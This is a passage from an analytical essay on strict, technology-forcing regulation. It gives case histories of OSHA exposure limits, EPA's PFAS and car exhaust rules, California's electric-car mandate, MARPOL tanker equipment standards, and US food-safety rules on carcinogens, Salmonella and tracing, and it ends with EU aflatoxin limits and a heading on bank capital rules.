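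White House review was another obstacle. From late 1975 until Ford left office, OSHA tried to issue a package of 13 health standards. The White House required a detailed economic justification for each, and only the coke oven rule got through.

Bingham adds that rules covering few companies went more smoothly. OSHA regulated the pesticide DBCP with relatively little trouble, while a noise rule that affected many industries languished. Industry didn't oppose every rule. After states and cities passed many different laws on labelling hazardous chemicals, companies pressed the Reagan administration for a single federal standard.

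### 428 limits in one rule

In 1989 OSHA tried something close to what Mendeloff had recommended. It had regulated only 24 substances individually since its creation and calculated that reviewing the rest the same way would take decades. It therefore issued limits for 428 substances in one rule. The rule lowered 212 existing limits and created 164 new ones. OSHA (1993) reports that the rule left 51 others unchanged and raised one. About 90% of the limits matched the recommendations of a professional body of industrial hygienists, and OSHA believed that employers could meet nearly all of them with equipment already on the market. It estimated that the rule would prevent 683 deaths and 55,000 illnesses a year.

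Industry groups sued because they thought the evidence was inadequate, and so did the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, which thought the limits did too little to protect workers. In *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. OSHA* (1992), a federal appeals court accepted much of both arguments and struck down the whole rule.

The court allowed OSHA to cover many substances at once but held that it had to justify each limit separately. The agency had to show that existing exposure posed a significant risk, that the new limit would reduce that risk, and that each affected industry could comply. For most substances, OSHA had summarised a few studies without estimating the risk. Its cost analysis was also crude. To decide whether dry cleaners could afford the limit on a common solvent, OSHA had compared their costs with the sales and profits of a sector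 that included funeral homes and barber shops.

The court found some of the limits too lax. OSHA expected that 40 of every 1,000 workers exposed to vinyl bromide at the new limit would die from it, and it hadn't claimed that a lower limit was infeasible. It said it lacked the time and staff to analyse the substance in detail. The law requires the most protective feasible limit, so OSHA could not lawfully accept a weaker one to save time. Mendeloff's five standards at 50% would have faced the same objection wherever a significant risk remained and industry could have met a stricter limit.

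This is better evidence of crowding out than anything in OSHA's earlier record, because the agency had adopted the milder limits and a strict statute helped to defeat them. But the statute was only part of the reason, since OSHA also lost on limits for which it had not shown a significant risk. The requirement to show one comes from a 1980 Supreme Court decision on OSHA's attempt to cut the benzene limit from 10 ppm to 1 ppm. A dispute over one strict limit therefore raised the burden of proof for hundreds of milder ones, though the Court might have imposed the same burden in a later case anyway.

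The court made the loss much larger by striking down all 428 limits. In Multinational Monitor (1992), the AFL-CIO's Seminario argued that it should have left the unchallenged limits in force and sent only the disputed ones back to OSHA. According to NOAA's *Introduction to Occupational Health*, OSHA has enforced only the limits that applied before the 1989 rule since 22 March 1993. Most of these date from 1971, when the agency adopted about 425 existing limits without hearings. The 164 substances that the 1989 rule had limited for the first time were left with no limits again.

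### PFAS in drinking water

A recent dispute concerns PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals that EPA has linked to cancer, liver damage and other diseases. In April 2024 EPA set limits for six of them in drinking water and gave water systems until April 2029 to comply. National Law Review's *EPA Proposes Changes to PFAS Drinking Water Rules* (2026) describes those limits and the changes EPA proposed on 18 May 2026.

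| Substance | Limit set in 2024 | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| PFOA and PFOS | 4 parts per trillion each | Keep the limit, but let systems request two more years |
| PFHxS, PFNA and GenX | 10 parts per trillion each | Withdraw |
| Mixtures of those three and PFBS | A combined risk score of 1 | Withdraw |

Chemical makers and other manufacturers had challenged the limits in court as arbitrary, and water utilities had also sued, arguing that polluters should pay for the clean-up instead of the utilities' customers (LaMotte, 2026, *Key landmark regulations against ‘forever’ toxins removed by Trump administration*). In May 2025, under a new administration, EPA announced that it would keep but delay the limits for PFOA and PFOS and drop the rest.

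EPA has found the limits hard to drop. Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water* records that the agency asked the court in September 2025 to cancel them without a full hearing. The court refused in January 2026, and in March it also refused to put that part of the case on hold. EPA then began the ordinary process of repealing a rule, and the court heard the full case in September. Jones (2026) reports in *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards* that neither proposal was final by 21 November, so the 2024 requirements still applied.

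EPA administrator Lee Zeldin promised "standards water systems can actually implement" in a statement quoted in The New Lede's *EPA walks back PFAS drinking water protections*. Yet the limits that EPA wants to keep are the strictest ones. EPA says it is withdrawing the others because the previous administration issued them without first completing a separate decision that those chemicals needed regulating. It adds that a new review could lead to stricter requirements. If the court agrees with EPA about the procedure, the case will resemble OSHA's 1989 attempt to regulate several substances quickly, which failed in court because the agency had skipped steps.

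The Safe Drinking Water Act may also be influencing EPA's choice. Environmental groups point out that it requires any revised standard to protect health at least as well as the old one. This provision is meant to preserve strict limits, but if it prevents EPA from raising a limit from 10 parts per trillion to, say, 20, an administration that finds the limit too strict has a reason to attack the whole rule as invalid instead.

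The delay for PFOA and PFOS is a more direct concession to implementability. EPA explains in its *Proposed PFOA and PFOS Compliance Extension Rule* (2026) that many water systems need more time to measure contamination, raise money, build and test treatment plants, and find staff to run them. Systems that receive the extension would still have to monitor their water, and those with 12 parts per trillion or more would have to take short-term steps to reduce exposure. A system that used the full extension would meet the limit for three of the first ten years after the rule's adoption instead of five, which is 40% less protection. The loss would be smaller for a system that could not have finished its treatment plant by 2029 anyway.

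## Case histories: car exhaust and oil tankers

The Clean Air Act of 1970 produced few limits on toxic air pollutants under section 112, but it was much more effective against car exhaust. For three pollutants, it set limits that no carmaker could then meet, and by the early 1980s nearly all new cars met two of them. In the same period, governments tried two kinds of rule to stop tankers from dumping oil at sea. Captains widely ignored limits on what they could discharge, but shipowners generally installed the equipment that the other rules required.

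### A 90% cut in car exhaust

Before 1970, American regulators mostly required controls that carmakers already knew how to build. The companies had little reason to develop better ones, and the federal government sued them for colluding to keep clean technology off the market. A 1969 settlement barred them from exchanging unpublished policies on pollution controls and from filing joint statements with the agencies that set limits. According to a chronology from MIT OpenCourseWare, the United States switched to technology-forcing rules in 1970 because the earlier approach had produced poor results.

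The new law required 1975 models to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburnt fuel) than 1970 models, and 1976 models to emit 90% less nitrogen oxides than 1971 models. Congress was dissatisfied with progress and wrote the limits, deadlines and enforcement programme into the statute, according to MECA's *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*.

The deadlines then moved five times:

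- In April 1973 EPA postponed the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits by a year. It had refused to do so in 1972, but a federal appeals court made it reconsider.
- In July 1973 it postponed the nitrogen oxide limit by a year.
- In 1974, after the Arab oil embargo, Congress postponed all three limits again.
- In March 1975 EPA granted another year for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, because it feared that the new catalytic converters would emit sulphuric acid.
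- In August 1977 carmakers were about to start building 1978 models that would break the law. Congress set new dates and relaxed the limit for nitrogen oxides.

| Pollutant | 90% cut, in grams per mile | Original model year | Model year in which the limit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981, with waivers for some models until 1983 |
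| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1994, after a limit of 1.0 from 1981 |

EPA set interim limits each time it granted a delay, so car emissions were still controlled. The interim hydrocarbon limit from 1975 was 1.5 grams per mile, 63% below the 1970 level. Most carmakers met it with a catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust pipe that turns hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide into water and carbon dioxide. The National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) credits the 1970 law with both this two-way converter and the three-way version of 1981, which also removes nitrogen oxides.

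Over the ten model years from 1975 to 1984, the hydrocarbon limits averaged 77% below the 1970 level. The average reduction would have been 90% under the original timetable and 63% if the interim limit had been permanent. By this measure, the strict rule achieved more than a moderate one would have, even though it was five years late.

The figures describe new cars in a laboratory test, but converters wear out. Leaded petrol ruins them, so EPA also had to make filling stations sell unleaded. Meanwhile, Americans drove more each year. Vehicles were still a major source of pollution after almost three decades of tightening rules, according to the National Research Council's *Air Quality Management in the United States* (2004).

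### Why carmakers couldn't ignore the deadline

The exhaust limits are a standard case in research on technology-forcing. In *Implementing technology-forcing policies*, Gerard and Lave (2005) used them to study what such rules need to work. The enforcement provisions are an obvious factor to consider.

The limit was a performance standard, and EPA checked compliance before a car went on sale. A manufacturer had to submit prototypes for testing and could not legally sell a model without a certificate. The penalty was up to $10,000 for each car sold without a certificate, more than most new cars then cost. In the fixed-penalty model, the firms with the highest costs pay the penalty instead of complying, but no carmaker could afford to do that here.

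The penalty was so large that a threat to use it against the whole industry was hardly credible. Stopping production at General Motors, Ford and Chrysler would have caused a recession. In 1973, the appeals court reviewing EPA's refusal to grant an extension reasoned that wrongly denying one would do more harm than wrongly granting one. A company could therefore expect some relief if every company failed to meet the standard.

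A carmaker could not count on relief from the 1975 limits if a rival met them. Honda had developed an engine that met them without a converter, and independent firms were eager to sell converters to anyone. The 1969 settlement also made it harder for the companies to hold back together. A carmaker that did nothing risked having no cars to sell while its competitors did, and that loss of sales was probably the credible threat.

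The law also let EPA extend a deadline by one year, but only if the company had tried in good faith and the technology was not available. This gave each company a reason to keep a record of real effort. Section 112 had no comparable way to adjust a limit that proved impossible to meet. Carlson and Burtraw argue in *Lessons from the Clean Air Act* that climate policies have to last for decades but also adapt to new scientific, technological and economic information. The exhaust rules lasted and adapted partly by luck, since the planned extensions ran out and Congress had to step in twice.

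### California's electric cars

In 1990 the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air pollution regulator, tried to force a bigger change. Its zero-emission vehicle mandate required that 2% of the cars large manufacturers offered for sale in the state in 1998 have no exhaust emissions. The share would rise to 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. In practice the mandate meant battery-powered cars, which nobody then sold on a commercial scale.

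CARB dropped the 1998 and 2001 steps in 1996. In 2001 it kept the mandate but reduced the requirement to between 4,450 and 15,450 vehicles starting in 2003, according to CARB's *California Light-Duty Motor Vehicle Emission Control Timeline* (2026). The 1990 rule would have required about 100,000. Carmakers then obtained a court order that temporarily blocked even the reduced requirement. CARB increasingly let them earn credit with hybrids and other very clean cars, and a natural-gas Honda was the first to qualify in one such category.

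Electric and plug-in hybrid cars first exceeded 10% of California's new car sales in 2021, 18 years late. Whether the mandate deserves credit is disputed. Legal Planet (2024) suggests that it may have prompted General Motors to build the EV1, an electric car of the 1990s. The mandate's credits later helped Tesla, which made its first quarterly profit, $11 million, in early 2013, when it sold $68 million of zero-emission credits to other carmakers. But batteries also became cheaper because of demand from makers of phones and laptops, and governments elsewhere subsidised electric cars heavily. The mandate probably helped, but it can't account for the whole increase.

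Like the exhaust limits, the mandate covered a few large firms and was easy to check, because CARB could count the cars. It failed for so long mainly because the technology was much further from ready than the catalytic converter had been. Industry already used catalysts, and a converter added a modest amount to the price of a car that otherwise drove much as before. An electric car of the 1990s was expensive and had a short range, so even a carmaker that built one had to find someone to buy it. Carmakers could comply with the exhaust limits without persuading customers to choose a cleaner car, because every new car had to meet them.

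California's rules also depend on federal permission. The Clean Air Act forbids states to set their own vehicle emission standards, but EPA must grant California a waiver unless it finds one of three grounds for refusal. Other states may then copy California's standard. EPA has granted more than 50 waivers since the 1960s (Mondaq, *Clearing The Air*, 2026).

In May 2025 Congress voted to disapprove three of them, including the one for Advanced Clean Cars II, which would require all new cars sold in the state to be zero-emission vehicles or plug-in hybrids by 2035. President Trump signed the disapprovals in June. Holland & Knight's *EPA Sends 4 More California Vehicle Emission Waivers To Congress* (2026) explains that Congress used the Congressional Review Act, which lets it cancel recent federal rules by a simple vote. Two official advisers, the Government Accountability Office and the Senate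 parliamentarian, had said that waivers weren't rules, so the act didn't apply. California and other states sued.

On 12 June 2026 EPA sent Congress four more waiver decisions, one of them from 2009. They covered greenhouse gases from cars, the earlier Advanced Clean Cars programme and small engines such as those in lawnmowers. California sued again, and on 2 September a federal court ordered EPA to restore the decisions to their previous legal status while the case continued.

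The 2025 vote could produce an unusual kind of crowding out. The Congressional Review Act forbids an agency to reissue a cancelled rule in "substantially the same" form unless Congress passes a new law. If the courts uphold the vote, opponents could argue that a waiver for a milder electric-car mandate is also forbidden. The strict rule would then have made a weaker one harder to adopt, but only because Congress used the Act to cancel the strict one. Nobody has yet tested this argument on a milder mandate.

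### Two ways to stop tankers from dumping oil

After a tanker unloads, about 0.4% of its cargo, or some 400 tons on an average voyage, still clings to the tanks. Captains used to fill some of the tanks with seawater as ballast, wash out the others, and pump the oily mixture overboard before reaching the next port. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, puts the total at a million tons or more a year.

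A 1954 treaty banned oil discharges within 50 nautical miles of land but left captains mostly free beyond that. A country that suspected a violation had to report it to the flag state, the country where the ship was registered. Flag states were generally reluctant to prosecute (Szepes, *MARPOL 73/78*). In the 1960s, oil companies led by Shell tried to prevent further regulation with a method called load on top. The crew let the oil float to the surface, pumped out the water underneath and loaded the next cargo on top of the remaining oil. Governments wrote the method into the treaty in 1969, along with new discharge limits.

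MARPOL, which replaced the earlier treaty, kept limits on discharges and added equipment standards. Its strictest limit allows a tanker to discharge no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity on a ballast voyage. For a ship that carries 100,000 tons, that is less than 7 tons instead of 400, a cut of over 98%.

The equipment standards require large tankers to have segregated ballast tanks, crude oil washing, or both, depending on when the ship was built. Segregated ballast tanks hold only seawater, so the ballast never touches oil. Crude oil washing cleans the cargo tanks with oil from the cargo instead of seawater, which leaves much less oily water to dispose of. Ships built before 1980 need one of the two, those built from 1980 to 1982 need segregated tanks, and those built later need both.

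| Rule | Who can detect a violation | When | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No visible oil within 50 miles of land or in protected areas | Air and naval patrols | During or soon after the discharge | Prosecution by the state that detects it |
| No more than 60 litres per mile elsewhere | Air and naval patrols | During or soon after the discharge | Prosecution by the flag state |
| No more than 1/15,000 of cargo capacity per voyage | Inspectors in oil-exporting ports | When the ship arrives to load | Prosecution by the detecting state or the flag state |
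| Segregated ballast tanks or crude oil washing | Inspectors in any port, and those who check the ship during construction | Before the ship sails and at any later port call | Prosecution, or detention of the ship |

To enforce the coastal limit, a patrol had to find a slick and show which ship had left it. Farther out, it also had to show that the ship had released more than 60 litres per mile, which is hard to judge from the air. It then had to leave the case to the flag state. The limit on total discharge was easier to check, because a tanker that arrived to load with clean tanks had almost certainly washed them into the sea. But only exporting countries could check this, and they had little reason to delay their own customers over oil that had mostly washed up on other countries' beaches.

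An inspector could check equipment at any port and at any time, because a tanker without the required ballast tanks would still lack them a month later. A port state could also detain the ship without waiting for the flag state to act, and the ship earned nothing while detained. Most owners never faced detention, because whoever approved a new ship's design could refuse it if it lacked the tanks.

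Mitchell (1994), in *Regime design matters*, found "dramatically higher" compliance with the equipment standards than with the discharge limits. The comparison is unusually good for a case history because both rules applied to the same countries over the same period and gave owners strong financial reasons to violate them. Mitchell gives four reasons for the difference: violations of the equipment standards were easier to see, sanctions were more believable, governments could use their existing inspection systems, and the standards prevented violations instead of punishing them afterwards.

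Discharge limits were cheaper than segregated tanks, but the limits failed. Segregated tanks added $5 million to the price of a ship and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, whereas careful handling could save $17,000 worth of oil per voyage. Oil companies therefore preferred discharge limits, which would also make independent shipowners conserve the companies' oil. The independents did not own the cargo, so they had less to gain from saving it. Many also had little interest in paying for equipment to retain it, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1991), so the rule had to be one that others could enforce on them.

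### How much oil stayed out of the sea?

Mitchell's comparison measures whether ships carried the equipment, not how much oil they released. Szepes cites estimates that ships put 2 million tons of oil into the sea each year in the late 1980s and 450,000 tons a year by 2007. That is a fall of more than three-quarters, but the estimates come from different sources and include accidents. Other changes in shipping may also have contributed to the fall.

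Crews can also bypass some equipment. Blank Rome's *Oily Water Pollution Prosecutions Continue* reports that in 2022 an American court convicted a ship manager and the chief engineer of the bulk carrier *Longshore* of falsifying records to hide discharges of oily bilge water that had not gone through the ship's separator. A separator protects the sea only if the crew runs it. Equipment standards are therefore most reliable when the equipment works without anyone's cooperation, as with segregated tanks, whose layout keeps ballast clean.

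Performance tests have a similar weakness. In 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

### How a stricter proposal helped

Most shipping states opposed the equipment standards but agreed to them largely because the United States was proposing double hulls, which would have cost even more. The stricter proposal made the more moderate one possible instead of crowding it out.

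The United States could also act alone. From June 1981, more than two years before MARPOL took effect, an American law applied equipment rules to foreign tankers entering the country's waters. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Navigation and Vessel Inspection Circular No. 1-81* (1981) gives guidance on enforcing that law. Owners who wanted to trade with the largest oil importer needed the equipment whatever their own governments decided. Mitchell's earlier paper, *Intentional Oil Pollution* (1993), emphasised this power, arguing that stronger international rules followed when the United States replaced Britain as the leading advocate. If a small country had proposed the same well-designed rule, it might not have been adopted.

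MARPOL needed a concession before it could take effect. The 1973 version required ratification by at least 15 states with half the world's merchant tonnage, but too few ratified it. In 1978 governments removed an obstacle to ratification by letting countries postpone the treaty's separate rules on chemicals, while tightening the rules for oil tankers. The combined treaty took effect in October 1983.

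### Conditions for meeting a demanding rule

For a demanding rule to work, the number of places where someone has to check compliance may matter more than the number of firms it covers. The exhaust limits suggest that such rules work best when they cover few firms, but tankers had many owners, and inspectors could still find the ships at the shipyards and ports they all had to use. Inspectors must also be able to measure the required result at those places. Authorities must be willing to impose the penalty, and the threat to detain one ship was more believable than the threat to close the American car industry.

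A built-in procedure for extending deadlines helps when nobody knows how fast technology will advance. It works better if each extension comes with an interim limit, as it did for exhaust, and if companies have to show that they tried to comply. Otherwise, companies may benefit from waiting. CARB's repeated retreats risked rewarding such delay, although keeping the 1998 deadline would have required carmakers to sell cars that few people wanted.

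These conditions come mostly from famous successes, and failed rules may have met them too. Another rule required the same few American carmakers to provide automatic crash protection, such as airbags, for front-seat occupants by July 1973. Regulators could check compliance with a crash test. Officials postponed the rule repeatedly and cancelled it in 1981, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that they had not justified the cancellation. The requirement did not apply to all new cars until the 1990 model year. One difference is that Congress had written the exhaust deadlines into law, while a regulator had set the airbag deadline, which later administrations could change.

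Estimating how often technology-forcing rules succeed would require a list of all such rules, including those that regulators abandoned before anyone wrote a case study. Of the three American vehicle rules described here, one brought large cuts roughly on time and two missed their first deadlines by more than 15 years.

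## Case histories: food safety

Congress set an even blunter rule for food in a 1958 law, twelve years before it told EPA to limit hazardous air pollutants without mentioning cost. The law's Delaney clause forbids the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, regardless of the dose or the additive's usefulness.

### A limit of zero

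The clause sets no numerical limit, so its strictness in practice depended on what laboratories could detect. In 1958 chemists could typically detect a contaminant at about one part per million, and by the 1980s they could detect many at one part per billion or less. A chemical that seeps into food from its packaging counts as an additive, so a trace undetectable in 1958 might later make a wrapper illegal. For such traces the rule became about a thousand times stricter, although Congress had not changed its text. Researchers were also testing more chemicals on animals, which lengthened the list of known carcinogens.

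Officials softened the rule where they could. In 1962 Congress let farmers give livestock carcinogenic drugs if an approved test found no residue in the meat. As tests improved, FDA had to decide how sensitive an approved test should be. It chose a level corresponding to a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million, which in effect turned "no residue" into a risk limit. In 1982 FDA also decided that the ban applied to an additive as a whole and not to each impurity in it, and a federal appeals court accepted this in 1984.

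Congress openly exempted saccharin from a strict safety rule. In 1977 FDA proposed to ban the sweetener after a Canadian study found bladder tumours in rats on a diet of 5% saccharin. Dieters and diabetics protested because it was the only artificial sweetener then on the American market. Congress suspended the ban within the year, required only a warning label, and kept renewing the suspension. Researchers later concluded that the tumours arose through a process specific to rats, so the ban would probably have prevented no cancers. Congress dropped the label requirement in 2000.

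Pesticides were harder to deal with because the law treated raw and processed food differently. EPA could weigh risks against benefits when it set limits for raw crops. But drying grapes into raisins or pressing seeds for oil can concentrate a residue above that limit, as LexPlug's *Les v. Reilly* explains, and the residue then counted as an additive. In 1988 EPA found that four pesticides it allowed in processed food caused cancer, but kept the approvals because it considered the risk negligible. According to ELR's *Les v. Reilly*, a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that this violated the Delaney clause.

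The strict statute crowded out a weaker rule that EPA had already adopted. A National Research Council committee had warned in 1987 that the clause might even increase risk, because it could force EPA to refuse a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk while a more dangerous old one stayed in use.

The blockage lasted four years. Growers feared losing pesticides they relied on, and environmental groups wanted limits that reflected how much fruit and juice children consume. In 1996 Congress voted unanimously to remove pesticide residues from the Delaney clause. The new test is "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from all exposure to a pesticide through food, water and household use, normally with an extra tenfold margin for children. It applies to raw as well as processed food, and to harms other than cancer. EPA had ten years to recheck more than 9,000 existing limits. As with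 air pollutants in 1990, Congress traded an absolute standard for much wider coverage. The court's refusal to relax the old rule probably helped, because it gave industry a reason to bargain.

The ban has held for other additives. In January 2025 the FDA revoked its approval of the dye Red No. 3 in food because the dye causes tumours in male rats, although the agency explained that the mechanism does not occur in humans.

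### Salmonella limits without enforcement

A limit of zero for *Salmonella* in raw meat would have taken much of that meat off the market. In 1996 the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), which inspects meat and poultry for the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), chose a much milder approach. It required every plant to identify the steps at which contamination could occur and control them. FSIS then tested the product to see whether the controls worked.

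FSIS's *Key Facts* (1996) explains that the agency based the *Salmonella* standards on a national survey and required each plant to do at least as well as that baseline. For ground beef, no more than 7.5% of samples could contain the bacteria. FSIS gave plants between 18 and 42 months to comply, depending on their size, and dropped a proposal to make slaughterhouses use antimicrobial treatments. It planned to tighten the standards later.

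Supreme Beef Processors, a Texas meat grinder, failed three rounds of tests. FSIS found *Salmonella* in 47% of samples in the first round and 20.8% in the second, although the company found it in exactly 7.5% of its own parallel samples in the second. After the third failure FSIS moved to withdraw its inspectors, which would have closed the plant, and the company sued.

In *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture* (Higginbotham, 2001), a federal appeals court ruled for the company. The law let USDA act against meat that insanitary conditions in a plant might have made harmful. Supreme Beef blamed its failed tests on the beef trimmings it bought. FSIS tested only the finished product, so a failure could reflect contamination that arrived with the meat. The court held that USDA couldn't use this provision to regulate a plant's raw materials. It also held that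 USDA couldn't treat meat as legally harmful because *Salmonella* had spread inside the plant, since normal cooking kills the bacteria.

CIDRAP's *Appeals court invalidates USDA's Salmonella standard for meat* (2001) reported that the ruling left USDA without authority to close a plant merely for exceeding the standard. The average plant already met the standard, so the obstacle to enforcing it was legal authority rather than stringency. USDA kept testing and used the results to decide which plants to examine. According to Food Engineering's *USDA to continue testing for Salmonella*, two failed sets of samples would trigger an in-depth review of a plant's safety system. Senator Tom Harkin proposed a bill to restore USDA's authority, but the meat industry opposed it, and an industry spokesman quoted by PBS Frontline said that Congress had already rejected the idea twice.

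FSIS could regain the power to keep contaminated poultry off the market by classing it as adulterated, which would make it illegal to sell. In August 2024 it proposed to do this for raw chicken and some turkey products. According to National Law Review, the proposal targeted products with at least 10 colony-forming units of *Salmonella* per gram (roughly 10 living bacteria) and any detectable amount of the types most dangerous to people. FSIS had also considered a limit for flocks arriving at the plant, but left it out because the research didn't support a threshold and small producers said the burden would be overwhelming.

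The chicken industry pointed to FSIS data in which 97% of whole birds and 93% of chicken parts tested negative, according to The National Provisioner. Consumer Reports replied that the bacteria infect about 1.35 million Americans a year, that chicken and turkey cause nearly a fifth of those infections, and that infections from poultry have been rising. Both could be right, because the share of positive samples doesn't reflect how many bacteria each sample contains or how dangerous those bacteria are, which the proposed limits were meant to capture.

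Comments closed on 17 January 2025, three days before the administration changed. FSIS received 7,089 comments, many from letter-writing campaigns, and withdrew the proposal in April. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency cited issues raised in the comments, which covered its legal authority, the science, the cost and the effect on small producers. In its *Special Alert* (2025), FSIS said it would consider updating the existing performance standards instead.

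Those standards still apply. In June 2026 FSIS announced a voluntary pilot, described in Food Safety Magazine's *USDA-FSIS Announces Pilot Program to Evaluate Salmonella Control Strategies* (2026). Participating plants either measure *Salmonella* at several points in their process or adopt a control step they have shown to work. FSIS will judge them on a period starting at 13 weeks instead of the usual 52, which should reveal a deteriorating plant sooner. In return, plants may ask to take fewer required samples, according to FSIS's *Constituent Update* (2026).

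The ambitious framework may have delayed a milder update by taking up several years of FSIS's time, but there is little sign that a milder rule had the support to pass. Food Safety Magazine reports that the chicken industry had backed a bill to deny the framework funding. The new administration might have withdrawn a moderate proposal too. Tighter performance standards would also have faced the enforcement problem from *Supreme Beef*.

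FSIS did adopt one strict limit. Since May 2024, raw breaded stuffed chicken, which often looks cooked, has counted as adulterated if its chicken contains 1 colony-forming unit or more of *Salmonella* per gram. The industry calls this "essentially a zero tolerance" and notes that only one outbreak has been linked to these products since 2015 (NCC Washington Report, *FSIS to Delay Rule on Raw Breaded and Stuffed Chicken Products*, 2025). FSIS postponed testing from May to November 2025, then postponed it again without setting a new date.

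The stated reason for the delay is measurement error. FSIS's *Delayed Verification Sampling of Not Ready-to-Eat Breaded Stuffed Chicken Products* (2025) reports that legal chicken with 0.9 units per gram has a 75% chance of failing the planned test. At 0.5 units the chance is still 40%. If errors were independent, acting only after two failed tests would reduce these figures to 56% and 16%, so a repeat test would help less with chicken just under the limit than with chicken well below it. It would also let more illegal chicken through. According to Beach (2026), in *Consumer Reports wants USDA to release information about Salmonella testing*, Consumer Reports considers the delay unfounded and has asked USDA to release its information on testing methods it had previously approved.

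A stricter limit would be easier to check because FSIS could test only for the presence of *Salmonella*, as it has long done with ready-to-eat food, but many more batches would fail. For now, the limit remains in the rules without the routine testing that was supposed to enforce it, which softens it in practice even if the technical reason for not testing is genuine.

### A tracing rule that depends on everyone

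When contaminated lettuce makes people ill, investigators must find out which farm it came from. A 2002 law required most food companies to record their immediate suppliers and customers. The Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 directed FDA to require additional records for high-risk foods, and FDA issued the rule in 2022. It covers foods such as leafy greens, soft cheeses and many kinds of seafood. According to NC State Extension's *FDA FSMA 204 Food Traceability Rule* (2026), the main requirements are that firms keep detailed records, including lot codes, at stages such as harvesting, packing, shipping and receiving, and be able to produce them within 24 hours.

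Grocery trade groups complained that the requirements were complex and burdened the whole supply chain, according to The Food Institute's *FDA Delays Food Traceability Rule, Industry Rejoices*. FDA acknowledged that even the few companies well placed to meet the January 2026 deadline depended on accurate data from partners who might not be ready.

Suppose a bag of lettuce passes through five businesses, and each has a 90% chance of keeping proper records. Only 59% of bags would have complete records. To raise that to 90%, about 98% of businesses would have to comply. If half of businesses had been ready in January 2026, only 3% of such chains would have had complete records. The real figure would be higher, because well-prepared firms tend to trade with one another, and partial records can still help an investigator. But a compliance rate that would be respectable for a pollution limit may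 achieve rather little for food tracing.

FDA (2025) announced in March 2025 that it intended to give firms another 30 months to comply but would not change the requirements. FDA's *Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods* (2025), published in August, formally proposed moving the compliance date to 20 July 2028. Congress then told FDA not to enforce the rule before that date. The requirements will therefore take effect at least 17 years after the statute that called for them.

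The delay may reduce protection less than its length suggests, because few chains would have been complete in 2026 anyway. That depends on firms using the extra time to prepare. The extensions for car exhaust came with interim limits, but FDA set no interim requirement that companies start sharing data before 2028.

FDA is also narrowing the rule's reach. Restaurants and food shops with annual sales up to $250,000 were already exempt. In October 2026 the agency published draft guidance saying it would not enforce the rule against those with sales up to $1 million, according to DLA Piper's *Food And Beverage News And Trends* (2026). These businesses come last in the chain, so the change would not affect farms' and distributors' records. But investigators often start from the place where people fell ill, and if a small restaurant hasn't kept lot codes, they may have to trace several possible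 shipments.

So far the rule's stringency has held, but its deadline and coverage have weakened. It hasn't displaced the milder 2002 record-keeping duty, which remains in force. An intermediate version that required less data or covered fewer foods might have started sooner, but the dispute has been mainly about the deadline and exemptions.

### Aflatoxin and African exports

Aflatoxins are poisons that moulds produce on groundnuts, maize and other crops, and they can cause liver cancer. Governments negotiate international limits for them in the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a body run by two United Nations agencies. Codex standards are voluntary, but under World Trade Organization rules, a country that sets a stricter limit may have to justify it scientifically.

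In 1999 Codex adopted an aflatoxin limit of 15 parts per billion for groundnuts intended for further processing. The European Union had first proposed 10, but it also settled on 15 after exporting countries objected. It kept a stricter limit of 4 parts per billion for groundnuts sold ready to eat, with no more than 2 of the most toxic aflatoxin.

*A Race to the Top?* (Otsuki, Wilson and Sewadeh, 2001) forecasts how new EU standards would affect African exports of nuts, cereals and dried fruit. It uses data on trade between nine African and 15 European countries from 1989 to 1998, when limits still differed among the European countries. It estimates that, compared with international standards, the EU standards would reduce exports by 64%, or $670 million, and prevent about 1.4 deaths per billion people a year. In a population of about 380 million, that is roughly one death prevented every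 two years, or about $1.3 billion in lost exports for each death prevented. The true cost would be lower, because exporters could sell some of the crop elsewhere.

The forecast became a standard example of a safety rule that costs poor countries a great deal for almost no benefit. According to the USDA Economic Research Service, two of the researchers behind it also predicted that trade in cereals and nuts would grow by more than $6 billion, or over 50%, if 46 countries all adopted the Codex level.

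The EU applied uniform aflatoxin limits from 2002. In *Does European aflatoxin regulation hurt groundnut exporters from Africa?*, Xiong and Beghin (2012) used several estimation methods and found no evidence that the limits had significantly reduced African groundnut exports. How much African countries produced mattered more. In the working-paper version, they conclude that domestic supply problems constrained exporters more than access to the European market did.

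I would trust the later result more for groundnuts, because it rests on trade after the change.

The forecast had to infer the effect of a uniform limit by comparing countries, and those with stricter limits may have bought less from Africa for other reasons. The two studies are still partly compatible, because Xiong and Beghin didn't examine cereals or dried fruit, and their finding of no significant effect doesn't rule out a modest loss. Some exporters may also have left the European market before 2002 because several countries already had strict limits.

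The EU kept its limit for ready-to-eat groundnuts but relaxed the one for groundnuts awaiting processing before it took effect. Codex still adopted a weaker standard, which other importing countries could use. The forecast of lives saved has held up better than the forecast of lost trade, since the later study gives no reason to think that the health benefit in Europe was larger than predicted.

Even the looser Codex limit on aflatoxin could save many more lives in Africa than the EU's limit saves in Europe. In many areas of Africa, people eat more of the affected crops and are more likely to carry hepatitis B, which makes aflatoxin far more likely to cause liver cancer. But much of the food never passes through a port or factory where an inspector could test it, because the families who grow it eat it themselves.

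## Case histories: international bank capital rules

Like Codex limits on food, international bank capital standards are voluntary. Supervisors have renegotiated them several times since the 1980s, and most countries have adopted some version. A simple example of a bank helps explain both the bargaining and the gap between adoption and compliance.

### What a capital ratio measures

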